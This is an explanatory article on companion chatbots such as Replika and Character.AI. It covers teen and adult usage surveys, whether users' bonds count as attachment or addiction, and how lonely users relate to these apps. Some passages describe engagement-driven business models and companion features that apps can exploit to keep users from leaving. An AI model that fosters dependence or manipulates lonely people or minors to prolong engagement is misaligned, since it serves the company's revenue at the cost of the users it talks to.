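# Loneliness, one-sided attachment and manipulation of minors by engagement-optimised chatbots

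## What are companion chatbots, and who uses them?

A companion chatbot is a conversational program that people use, or a company sells, as a friend, partner or confidant rather than mainly as a tool for tasks. Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz are among the best-known products. Users pick or design a character, then exchange messages or voice calls with it, sometimes for years. Many say the chats comfort them. Psychologists, parents and lawmakers worry that lonely people and minors may come to depend on a program that has no commitment to them in return, and that companies whose income depends on long conversations have a reason to encourage that dependence.

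Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* traces the idea of companion chatbots to ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created in 1966. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports over 660 million users for XiaoIce, a Chinese companion that began at Microsoft, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million users for Chai and 2.5 million users for Replika. Only the Character.AI figure is expressly for active users, so these figures indicate scale but don't support a ranking.

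General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are a different product. Their makers build them for many tasks, from homework to programming, and they have no fixed role in the user's private life. De Freitas distinguishes companions from assistants by purpose: companions respond with empathy where assistants stay neutral, pursue no particular task, and are designed for a long-term bond. In practice the categories overlap, because people can also tell ChatGPT about a bad day. Much of the disagreement over how many people "have an AI companion" is about whether to count those conversations.

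### How software comes to feel like company

Current companion chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To turn the model into a companion, the company (or, on Character.AI, often another user) writes a description of a character that gives its name, past, way of talking and attitude to the user. The app places this description before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. The model then produces each reply by predicting how the text would continue with that character speaking.

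The model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the app saves the chat, or a list of facts drawn from it, and copies the relevant parts into the model's input before the next reply. If a user mentions on Monday that they have a maths exam on Thursday, the app can include that note on Thursday evening, and the character asks how it went. To the user, this looks a lot like someone cared enough to remember.

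Companion chatbots also reply within seconds, even at three in the morning, and answer the tenth complaint about the same ex-boyfriend as patiently as the first. De Freitas argues that they may exceed human partners in this respect, since they are always available and reliably validate feelings without seeming to judge. They also behave as though they had problems and vulnerabilities of their own, so the user can look after them as well as talk to them.

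Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. People do it with cars and pets, and companion apps give them far more reason to. Scientific American cites a Stanford University study of students who used Replika, in which 90% thought their companion "humanlike" and 81% credited it with intelligence. Anthropomorphism need not involve a mistaken belief, since a user can know that the character is software and still feel snubbed by a curt reply.

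A related term, "parasocial relationship", describes the relationship a person feels they have with a figure who does not know them. Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl used it in 1956 to describe how audiences came to feel that they knew television and radio hosts who chatted to them as if to a friend. The concept only partly fits chatbots, which, unlike television hosts, answer every time and use what the user told them last week. The relationship is still one-sided, since only the human has anything at stake.

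### What the companies sell

Companion apps are usually free to start. They make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases (extra messages, pictures, voice calls) and advertising. Each of these ties revenue to engagement, meaning measured use such as session length, number of messages or return visits. The link is strongest for advertising, because every additional minute of use gives the app more ad space to sell. In-app purchases work similarly, because someone who runs out of free messages in the middle of an argument with a character is likely to buy more.

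Subscriptions also give companies a reason to seek engagement, though a less obvious one. A flat monthly fee does not rise with the number of messages, and each reply uses computing power, so a subscriber who talks all night adds to the company's costs without adding to its income. But people who come back every day are more likely to renew than people who have gradually stopped using the app. De Freitas says that consumer companion apps "typically monetize engagement", which is a fair summary, though subscriptions reward return visits more than the number of messages.

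Minors have had easy access. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a report for the American children's media group Common Sense Media, point out that some platforms claim to be for adults but rely on users to state their own age, and that Character.AI was openly marketing to children as young as 13. (It has since closed open-ended chat to under-18s.)

### What loneliness means and how researchers measure it

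Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. A person can be alone without being lonely, and a teenager with four hundred contacts may be very lonely if they have nobody to sit with at lunch.

Researchers measure loneliness by asking people about it, usually with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced in 1978. The current version has 20 questions on topics such as lacking companionship or feeling close to people, each answered from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Researchers reverse the scores for positively worded questions and add up the answers, giving a total from 20 to 80. Large surveys often use a shorter version that asks how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated, with totals from 3 to 9. These three questions avoid the word "lonely", which some people are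 reluctant to apply to themselves. Other surveys ask directly how often the respondent feels lonely, and some experiments ask how lonely a person feels right now, before and after a chat. A person can feel less lonely right after a chat and still show no change on the 20-question scale a month later.

### How common is it?

The most quoted figure is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. It comes from Robb and Mann, who surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. They asked how often respondents interacted with AI companions, and the 72% includes everyone who gave an answer other than "never". They classed the 52% who did so at least a few times a month as regular users.

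A few months later, from 25 September to 9 October 2025, the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 64% of them used an AI chatbot of any kind.

These two figures cannot both be right if the words mean the same thing to respondents, because companions are a subset of chatbots and the share who have used one should be the smaller number. The definition is probably the cause. Robb and Mann told respondents that companions are "like digital friends or characters", named Character.AI and Replika, and added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. They excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions, but a 14-year-old who once asked ChatGPT for advice about a friend could reasonably answer yes. In *One-Third of Teens Are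 as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025), Robb wonders whether some teenagers conflated companions with the language models that power them, but maintains that it is "likely still a lot of kids".

The two surveys' results are much closer on what teenagers do with chatbots. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports what teenagers in the same Pew survey said they use chatbots for. The table shows these answers alongside the others, with every percentage a share of all teenagers, including those who don't use chatbots.

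| What US teenagers aged 13 to 17 reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of an AI companion (ChatGPT can count) | 72% | Robb and Mann |
| Any use of an AI chatbot | 64% | Faverio and Sidoti |
| Using a companion at least a few times a month | 52% | Robb and Mann |
| Practising conversation or social skills with a companion | 18% | Robb and Mann |
| Casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% | McClain and colleagues |
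| Using a companion daily | 13% | Robb and Mann |
| Emotional or mental health support from a companion | 12% | Robb and Mann |
| Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
| A companion as a friend or best friend | 9% | Robb and Mann |
| Any use of Character.AI | 9% | Faverio and Sidoti |
| Romantic or flirtatious interaction with a companion | 8% | Robb and Mann |

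Two teams using different samples and wording both found that 12% of respondents used chatbots for emotional support. Their agreement is better evidence than either team's headline figure, and it suggests that about one in eight American teenagers used chatbots this way in 2025. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a somewhat higher figure of 18% from another national survey, by The Rithm Project, for the wider category of "personal and relational support".

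The Character.AI row leaves out teenagers who use only Replika, Talkie or PolyBuzz, because Character.AI was the only dedicated companion among the six products Pew asked about. Its use was 14% among teenagers in households earning under $75,000 a year and 7% among those in richer households. Far more teenagers (59%) used ChatGPT, and a fair amount of teenage confiding probably goes to an assistant that wasn't designed for it.

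Robb and Mann also combined conversation practice, emotional support, role-play, friendship and romance into a single figure of 33% for "social interaction and relationships". Scientific American reported this as 33% who "have relationships or friendships" with chatbots, more than three times the share who called one a friend. The reasons users gave most often were entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%). Fewer than one in ten said that a companion helped them feel less lonely, and 80% spent more time with their friends than with companions. But a third of users had at some point discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a person.

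### "You or a friend of yours"

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, reports much higher figures for friendship and romance. In *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), 42% of high school students said that they or a friend had used AI "as a friend/companion" during the 2024–25 school year, and 19% said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI. These figures cover any chatbot, including one inside another tool. The sample was about 1,000 students in grades 9 to 12, according to Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025).

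That wording inflates the number a lot. Suppose each student thinks of four friends as well as themselves, and that 4% of students, distributed at random, have had an AI romance. The chance that none of the five has had one is 0.96⁵, or about 0.82, so roughly 18% of students would truthfully answer yes. For friendship, a true rate of 10% would produce 41%. The real rates behind the 19% and 42% could be higher than these illustrative ones, because friends resemble each other and don't tell each other everything. Still, the calculation shows that the figures are compatible with Robb and Mann's 8% and 9%, which looked much lower.

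Reports of these figures often omit that they include respondents' friends. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* reports, without that qualifier, that 42% of adolescents use chatbots for friendship-related purposes and 19% for romantic relationships. Axios' *AI companions* reports a different 42%, from the safety-software company Aura, which found that children used AI for companionship "42% of the time". That figure is a share of use, not a share of children.

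### Newer figures, younger children and adults

Common Sense Media ran another survey in March 2026, of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 86% used some form of AI, but this included the summaries at the top of search results, which are hard to avoid. The figure for chatbots alone was 67%. Among children who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all the children surveyed. That is well above the 12% who reported getting emotional support a few months earlier, but discussing feelings is a broader category, and only 13% of AI users did so at least weekly. Only 5% of all the children said they would turn to a chatbot first with such a problem, compared with 14% of those who often felt lonely. A single survey cannot explain this difference, because loneliness may lead children to use chatbots, chatbot use may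 lead to loneliness, or something else may cause both.

Many children below the usual minimum age of 13 use chatbots or companions. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on a separate sample of 1,211, found that more than a third of 9-year-olds had done so. Chatterjee's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from the same research that the share was nearly three-quarters by age 13. The March survey had found 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds using chatbots, more than this one found for chatbots and companions together. Since surveys by the same organisation can differ by ten points, small changes from year to year are weak evidence of a trend. The newer survey also doesn't show how many children had used a companion, because it counted chatbots and companions together.

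There is less evidence from outside the United States. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people across the world and found that 33% said they had an AI companion, while around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Most of those with a companion therefore also had a close friend.

Adults report less of this. In February 2026, 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, 1 in 5 used them for emotional support, twice the overall rate (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The Next Web (2026), citing the same research, notes that about half of American adults do not use chatbots,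 so the share of chatbot users who seek companionship from them is closer to 8%.

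## Is the bond an attachment, a one-sided relationship or an addiction?

Some companion users talk to the same character every day and say they love it, and researchers disagree about what to call this bond. De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, argues that it is attachment, the kind of bond a child has with a parent. Others compare it to a fan's feeling for a celebrity, or to compulsive gambling. The choice of word affects what people think should be done. If the bond is an attachment, the main danger is losing the companion and cutting users off may hurt them, whereas cutting them off may be the treatment for an addiction, where the main danger is continued use. In July 2026, China banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence", and Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that some users now feel an "emotional void".

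### The four markers of attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and the adults who look after them. He proposed that distress activates an innate system that drives people towards someone they see as protective. Psychologists later extended the theory to adults.

Psychologists recognise an attachment by four markers. People try to stay close to the attachment figure (proximity maintenance) and feel sadness and longing when they lose contact (separation distress). They go to the figure for comfort when they are upset (safe haven). The figure's support gives them the confidence to do other things (secure base), as when a toddler explores a playground while glancing back at a parent.

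De Freitas argues that companion users show all four. For staying close, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users, who talked to the app daily. Some kept it open while they worked. He also cites a survey from *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), which asked 101 members of Replika forums how close they felt in eight relationships, partly by having them choose among seven pictures of two increasingly overlapping circles. Respondents felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and only a close family member ranked higher.

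These respondents were unusual, though, in feeling about as close to their colleagues as to the apps and brands they used. ChatGPT users who answered a similar survey ranked the assistant below every human relationship, so the result doesn't apply to chatbots in general.

Evidence of the safe-haven marker is easy to find, because users readily say they turn to chatbots for comfort. In one study De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. But people also turn to music or chocolate when upset, so comfort-seeking alone is weak evidence of attachment.

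De Freitas acknowledges that the secure-base evidence is the most tentative. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who had no app. He also points to teenagers who practise social skills with a companion. Neither finding shows that users explore more because they have the companion to return to. Such studies also rarely compare companions with other support, such as a weekly phone call, which might have helped the students as much.

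### What happened when companions changed

The main evidence on separation distress is *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), by De Freitas, Castelo and two colleagues, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It centres on two occasions when a company abruptly changed a chatbot that people were fond of.

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

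The other change came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Many users found GPT-5 colder. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, and OpenAI made the old model available again.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on an analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on Replika and 15% on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed".

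The removal of erotic role-play almost certainly caused the rise in negativity on the Replika forums. In the 2024 version of their study, which covers only Replika, De Freitas and colleagues found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Some users were grieving, but many were angry that Luka had taken away something they had paid for, so it is less clear how much of the negativity was grief. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, while posts with mental-health terms rose from 4 to 63, out of 9,721 posts after the change. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad, and found that 40 linked the sadness to the total loss of the companion.

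To separate mourning from disappointment, the researchers asked 120 Replika users, with an average age of 51, to imagine permanently losing their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. Two questions measured mourning, including one about whether life would have less meaning. On a 100-point scale, mourning averaged 74.8 for a pet, 64.0 for Replika and 46.6 for a brand. All the other products also scored lower than Replika. Yet users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app (75.4) as their Replika (74.9). It seems they expected to miss Replika in a different way from a useful product.

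Replika's chief executive helped to recruit the survey's respondents through the company's official channels, which probably attracted its keenest users. The list of losses didn't include the loss of a person, so the survey can't show whether losing a companion chatbot feels like a bereavement.

An experiment with 320 users of various companion apps gives better evidence about what causes the distress. Researchers randomly assigned participants to imagine an update that made their companion cold or one that left it unchanged. Average mourning was 50.6 after the cold update and 8.5 when nothing changed. When users could restore the old companion after the cold update, the average was 39.0. In a further experiment, the imagined update improved the companion, which could hold thousands more conversations at once and was deeply in love with over 600 other users. Participants agreed that it was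 more capable, but mourned far more than people whose companion had not changed (40.0 against 13.9). Ordinary dissatisfaction with a product doesn't explain that, though all of these reactions were to imagined events.

De Freitas goes further and calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects, meaning that they provoke attachment especially strongly. He says they have seven features, including constant availability, apparent empathy and an appearance of needing care, which apps can exploit to keep users from leaving. In his comparison, no other kind of attachment figure has all seven. But he assigned the features by judgement, and his own surveys only partly support the idea. Users felt closer to their families than to Replika and expected to mourn a pet more than Replika, although families and pets have fewer of the seven features.

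### The case that it is neither attachment nor addiction

A sceptic could accept all of these findings and still doubt that the bond is a true attachment, or that heavy use is a distinct behavioural addiction. These doubts are stronger when the terms are defined more strictly.

Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who tested Bowlby's theory, reserved "attachment" for a lasting bond with a particular, irreplaceable individual who gives the person a sense of security. Someone who switches to a rival app and feels fine within a week was getting comfort from the first chatbot but was not attached to it in this sense. The Replika users who wanted their old companion back, rather than just any companion, come closer to attachment. A single survey of how close users feel to a chatbot can't establish attachment, because it can't show that the bond lasts or makes them feel secure.

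The usual test for behavioural addiction has six components. The activity dominates the person's thoughts (salience), and they use it to change their mood (mood modification). They need more and more of it (tolerance), feel bad without it (withdrawal), let it damage their relationships or work (conflict), and go back to it after trying to stop (relapse). Researchers checked 334 Reddit posts against these components, according to UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* Their study, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes escapist role-play, "pseudosocial" companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people can't stop asking questions.

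Posts like these can show that some people have several of the symptoms, but not how common this is or whether the chatbot is the cause of their problems. Someone may stay in bed all day talking to a character because they are depressed. To establish a *distinct* addiction, researchers would have to rule that out, preferably by following people over time. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) also proposes treating heavy chatbot use as a behavioural addiction, but it is a viewpoint article and doesn't test the idea.

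The same behaviour can count as evidence of either attachment or addiction. If a user is miserable while the app is down, an attachment researcher would see separation distress and an addiction researcher would see withdrawal. The definitions overlap too. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes one study that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. Loss of control is a better way to tell the two apart, because people with an addiction often want to stop but can't, while people who love someone usually don't want to stop seeing them.

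"Attachment" reasonably describes the closeness and grief of some adult Replika users, although evidence that the chatbot serves as a secure base is limited. The case for a separate chatbot addiction is weaker. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) warn that applying clinical criteria to chatbot use risks treating ordinary behaviour as an illness.

### Is the bond one-sided if the chatbot answers?

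Chatbots reply to their users, unlike the television hosts Horton and Wohl described. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* that a purely one-sided model can't fully capture the bond. They interviewed 52 adults in China who had emotional bonds with AI, of whom 35 described the relationship as romantic and 17 as a friendship. Some believed that the AI truly liked and understood them.

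Few of them were simply mistaken about what they were talking to. Twenty-one spoke of the AI as having its own consciousness, but in many of those conversations they also acknowledged that it was a program. Chen and colleagues explain this with "emotional realism", the idea that the relationship feels authentic because the user's own emotions are real. People can likewise cry at a film while knowing that nobody has died. This may be why reminding users that they are talking to software doesn't necessarily weaken the bond.

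Although "parasocial" poorly describes a conversation that goes both ways, it still describes the commitment well, because only the user makes one. Users may even feel obligations towards the companion. Some of the interviewees felt guilty about neglecting their AI or comforted it when it seemed upset. The company behind the character has its own commercial and legal interests and can change the character overnight. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself, but that it risks leaving users vulnerable to what the company does.

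### What a high score on a dependence scale means

Researchers usually measure these bonds by asking people how far they agree with a list of statements. Chen and colleagues used their interviews to develop the 20-statement Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI), which they tested on 673 chatbot users in China. Its four dimensions are emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. They designed it to be neutral about whether a bond is healthy, so a high score indicates a strong bond but not necessarily a harmful one. Some kinds of bond may also score higher than others because most of the interviewees were young women in AI romances. A user who thinks of the chatbot as a best friend could be devoted to it and still score low on romantic intimacy.

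Other scales are designed to measure dependence or problematic use. Milton and colleagues gave statements from several of them to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. They also asked directly whether each person felt dependent on AI chatbots, and 74 agreed. The table shows the median answer to each of five statements, where 1 is the lowest possible answer.

| Statement | Highest possible answer | Median, people who felt dependent | Median, everyone else |
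|---|---|---|---|
| "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" | 5 | 1 | 1 |

People who called themselves dependent scored higher on most of these statements, but their overall scores on every dependence scale were still on the "disagree" side. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match what young adults mean by dependence. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship-related reasons. The others mostly described using ChatGPT for coursework, code and decisions, and worried that their skills were fading.

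The scales aren't necessarily wrong, since they may measure something more severe than the everyday sense of "dependent", in which people also say they depend on their phones. But researchers can't treat them as interchangeable with a direct question. A high score shows that someone agreed with the scale's statements more strongly than most people did, on the day they answered. It does not show that they have a disorder, that the chatbot has harmed them, or that they depend on it for companionship.

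Time spent with a chatbot cannot replace a scale that measures dependence. Milton and colleagues found that people who felt dependent used chatbots more often than others, typically several times a day instead of several times a week, but found no significant difference in how long their sessions lasted. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use a chatbot a similar amount, one for fun and the other to get through the evening.

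### Looking at the conversations themselves

People may also misjudge or understate what they do. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites research in which the chat logs of 92.9% of users showed companionship-like behaviour, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for finding signs of dependence in the chats themselves. It defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for support, which need not be a problem. Reliance becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. The taxonomy lists 14 behaviours related to overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm, because a person can rely heavily on a chatbot without coming to harm.

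Five of the researchers applied it to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%).

Much of the 63.2% comes from behaviour that is normal on a companion app. The most common sign, found in 58 conversations, was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its "life as a spy". The next most common, found in 35, was sharing details of one's private life. Emotional dependence appeared in 16 conversations, or 14% of the total. One user told a companion, "Sometimes I feel like you don't care if I come around anymore", but that kind of distress appeared in only two conversations. Five conversations contained 61% of the user messages that showed any of the behaviours.

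The harm figure needs similar care because it includes anger and sadness that arose from the chat. In six conversations the harm was "dependency", which is hard to distinguish from emotional dependence on the overreliance list. The two lists are therefore less separate than intended, and part of the overlap between overreliance and harm may come from the definitions.

Compulsive use is also hard to detect from transcripts. The researchers found only one instance of compulsive return, but someone who opens the app forty times a day may not mention it to the chatbot. Many of the records were also short. Among the 63 people whose chats had usable timestamps, half had histories covering about two and a half hours or less.

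Longer records are hard to get because the conversations are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is using court documents to study how unhealthy attachments develop over time. These documents can follow a relationship from its harmless beginnings, but only in cases that ended in a lawsuit. The team is also simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users, which avoids exposing real people to harm but can't show whether a real person would have become attached.

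## Why are lonely people more likely to become attached?

Researchers have proposed four reasons why loneliness might lead people to bond with a chatbot. Lonely people may be quicker to see a machine as a person, or may want a substitute for the company they lack. They may like talking to something that can't reject them. Some people worry so much about being abandoned that they find it hard to give up a companion that is always there.

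Calling lonely people "vulnerable" to companion chatbots can mean that they use the chatbots more, that they bond more strongly for the same amount of use, or that the same bond harms them more. People often merge these claims, but each needs its own evidence. Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from adults, and a later section discusses whether the same mechanisms are stronger in teenagers.

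### Seeing a person in the machine

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed in *On seeing human* that people anthropomorphise more when what they know about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit the object, when they want to understand what the object will do, and when they lack connection with other people. Chatbots encourage the first of these in everyone because they talk. According to the theory, lonely users also have a motive to see the chatbot as a person.

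Early tests supported this. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) found that chronically lonely people saw gadgets as more humanlike. Participants who were made to feel lonely, for instance by being told they were the type to end up alone, saw pets as more humanlike and believed more strongly in religious agents such as God. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci, 2016) found the link with loneliness again in 178 people, using objects such as an alarm clock that moves away from the sleeper. Reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them anthropomorphise less, which suggests that the need for connection is a cause of anthropomorphism.

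A larger study, *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024), repeated the questionnaire part of the 2008 research with 885 Americans but found little or no link. The editor who handled the study summarised the wider evidence in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Chambers, 2024), noting that later attempts to induce loneliness had also produced mixed results. The researchers acknowledged in their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750* that many answers were at the bottom of the scale. If almost nobody thinks an alarm clock has feelings, loneliness has little room to make a difference, so chatbots should be a better test.

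### A three-week trial with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof and earned bonuses for regular use. The 155 who finished did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

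The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (including satisfaction with friends, family and community) or in how much they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. But the Replika group wanted company more, averaging 1.95 on a five-point scale on day 7, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar on day 14 but no longer significant on day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a stronger desire to connect with other people. But the questions were only about whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and some may have had Replika in mind.

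Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more on day 1, before they knew which task they would get, later saw Replika as more humanlike. The correlation was 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Loneliness, which the researchers measured with the 20-question UCLA scale, had a correlation of only 0.03 with seeing Replika as humanlike. A possible reason is that a person can be lonely for so long that they stop looking for company.

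People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52). They also tended to think Replika had been more helpful, so these reports weren't mainly complaints.

These findings don't establish that wanting company makes people see Replika as human, or that seeing it as human then changes their relationships. Participants were randomly assigned to Replika or word games, so randomisation supports only the comparison between those two groups. People who wanted company or saw the chatbot as human may have differed from the rest in other ways. Guingrich and Graziano found, for example, that participants with warmer attitudes to AI also anthropomorphised more. It is also unclear whether seeing Replika as human came before the changes in relationships, because participants answered questions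 about both in the same surveys. Someone who felt that Replika had helped them get on with their sister might see it as more human as a result.

The word-game players give another reason for caution, because those who attributed more humanlike qualities to the games also reported larger effects on their relationships (0.33). Seeing a word game as humanlike seems unlikely to change someone's relationships, so part of this link probably comes from the way some people answer questionnaires. Participants who anthropomorphised Replika more did not score differently on the separate social health scale. To establish the causal chain, researchers would have to randomise its steps, for example by giving half the participants a version of the same chatbot that sounds less like a person.

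### Replacing missing company

Social compensation is the idea that people with poor offline relationships look for replacements elsewhere. Researchers first applied it to the internet in general, arguing that people go online to meet needs that are not met offline. If it also explains the use of companion chatbots, the loneliest users should rely on them most.

For *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (2025), Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 adults, mostly American, who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Lonelier people had slightly longer sessions (a correlation of 0.10) but did not use the chatbot significantly more often. Companionship made up about 12% of the reasons people gave for starting, compared with 31% for curiosity about the technology and 26% for entertainment. Some users may be compensating for loneliness, but most gave other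 reasons for starting.

Liu and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with loneliness when the others were held equal. Session length did not significantly predict loneliness. The strongest predictors were neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood (0.36), and having a small social network (0.32). Problematic use (0.17) and low agreeableness (0.15) were weaker predictors. A figure of 0.36 means that people one standard deviation higher in neuroticism, roughly the typical distance from the average, were 0.36 standard deviations lonelier. The full model accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness.

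Use may still matter indirectly. If long sessions lead to problematic use, and problematic use makes people lonelier, then holding problematic use equal hides that effect. Liu and colleagues estimated this indirect effect separately and found it statistically significant but tiny (0.018). A single survey also can't show whether the loneliness or the problematic use came first.

### Seven kinds of user

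The same researchers used an algorithm to sort the respondents into seven groups, each with similar answers. The table shows how many standard deviations each group was above or below the average for all users.

| Profile named by Liu and colleagues | Share of users | Session length | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Adjusted Moderate Users | 23% | +0.19 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
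| Fulfilled Dependent Users | 18% | +0.68 | −0.24 | +0.75 |
| Lonely Light Users | 15% | +0.05 | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely Moderate Users | 14% | −0.27 | +0.68 | +0.59 |
| AI-Wary Light Users | 12% | −0.31 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially Challenged Frequent Users | 11% | −0.52 | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| Disengaged Light Users | 8% | −0.60 | −0.01 | −0.56 |

The Fulfilled Dependent and Lonely Moderate groups both scored high on problematic use. But the Fulfilled Dependent users had adequate social lives, were less lonely than average and said the chatbot had improved their dealings with people. The Lonely Moderate users had few contacts and preferred chatbots to humans.

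Liu and colleagues conclude that similar patterns of use can lead to very different outcomes. Their figures only partly support this, because the two groups used chatbots differently. The Fulfilled Dependent users, who were less lonely, had sessions that were longer by almost one standard deviation. Loneliness was also one of the characteristics used to define the groups, so it can't be treated as an outcome of belonging to one.

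Other profiles suggest that lonely people are not the only ones who confide in chatbots. The Well-Adjusted Moderate users, the largest group, were outgoing and had plenty of friends. They mostly started out of curiosity and stayed for emotional support. The Socially Challenged Frequent users came for companionship and had little trust in strangers or people they knew.

These groups overlap. A standard measure of how well people fit their assigned group, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.04, so the typical user fitted a neighbouring group about as well as their own. The profiles are useful as rough descriptions, but a different sample might produce different ones.

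### A listener that can't reject you

A friend who is told about a problem may disapprove, be busy or need support themselves. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions and found that people valued the availability and lack of judgement that De Freitas describes, as well as the anonymity and the fact that confiding in a chatbot burdened nobody. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (2026) adds that users control the pace of the conversation, which may appeal to people who are anxious in company because nobody will wonder why they are slow to reply.

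Some of Liu and colleagues' respondents described their companion as a safe place to talk when they felt lonely but didn't want to face people. But *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes a study in which some users felt uncomfortable about being judged by the AI itself.

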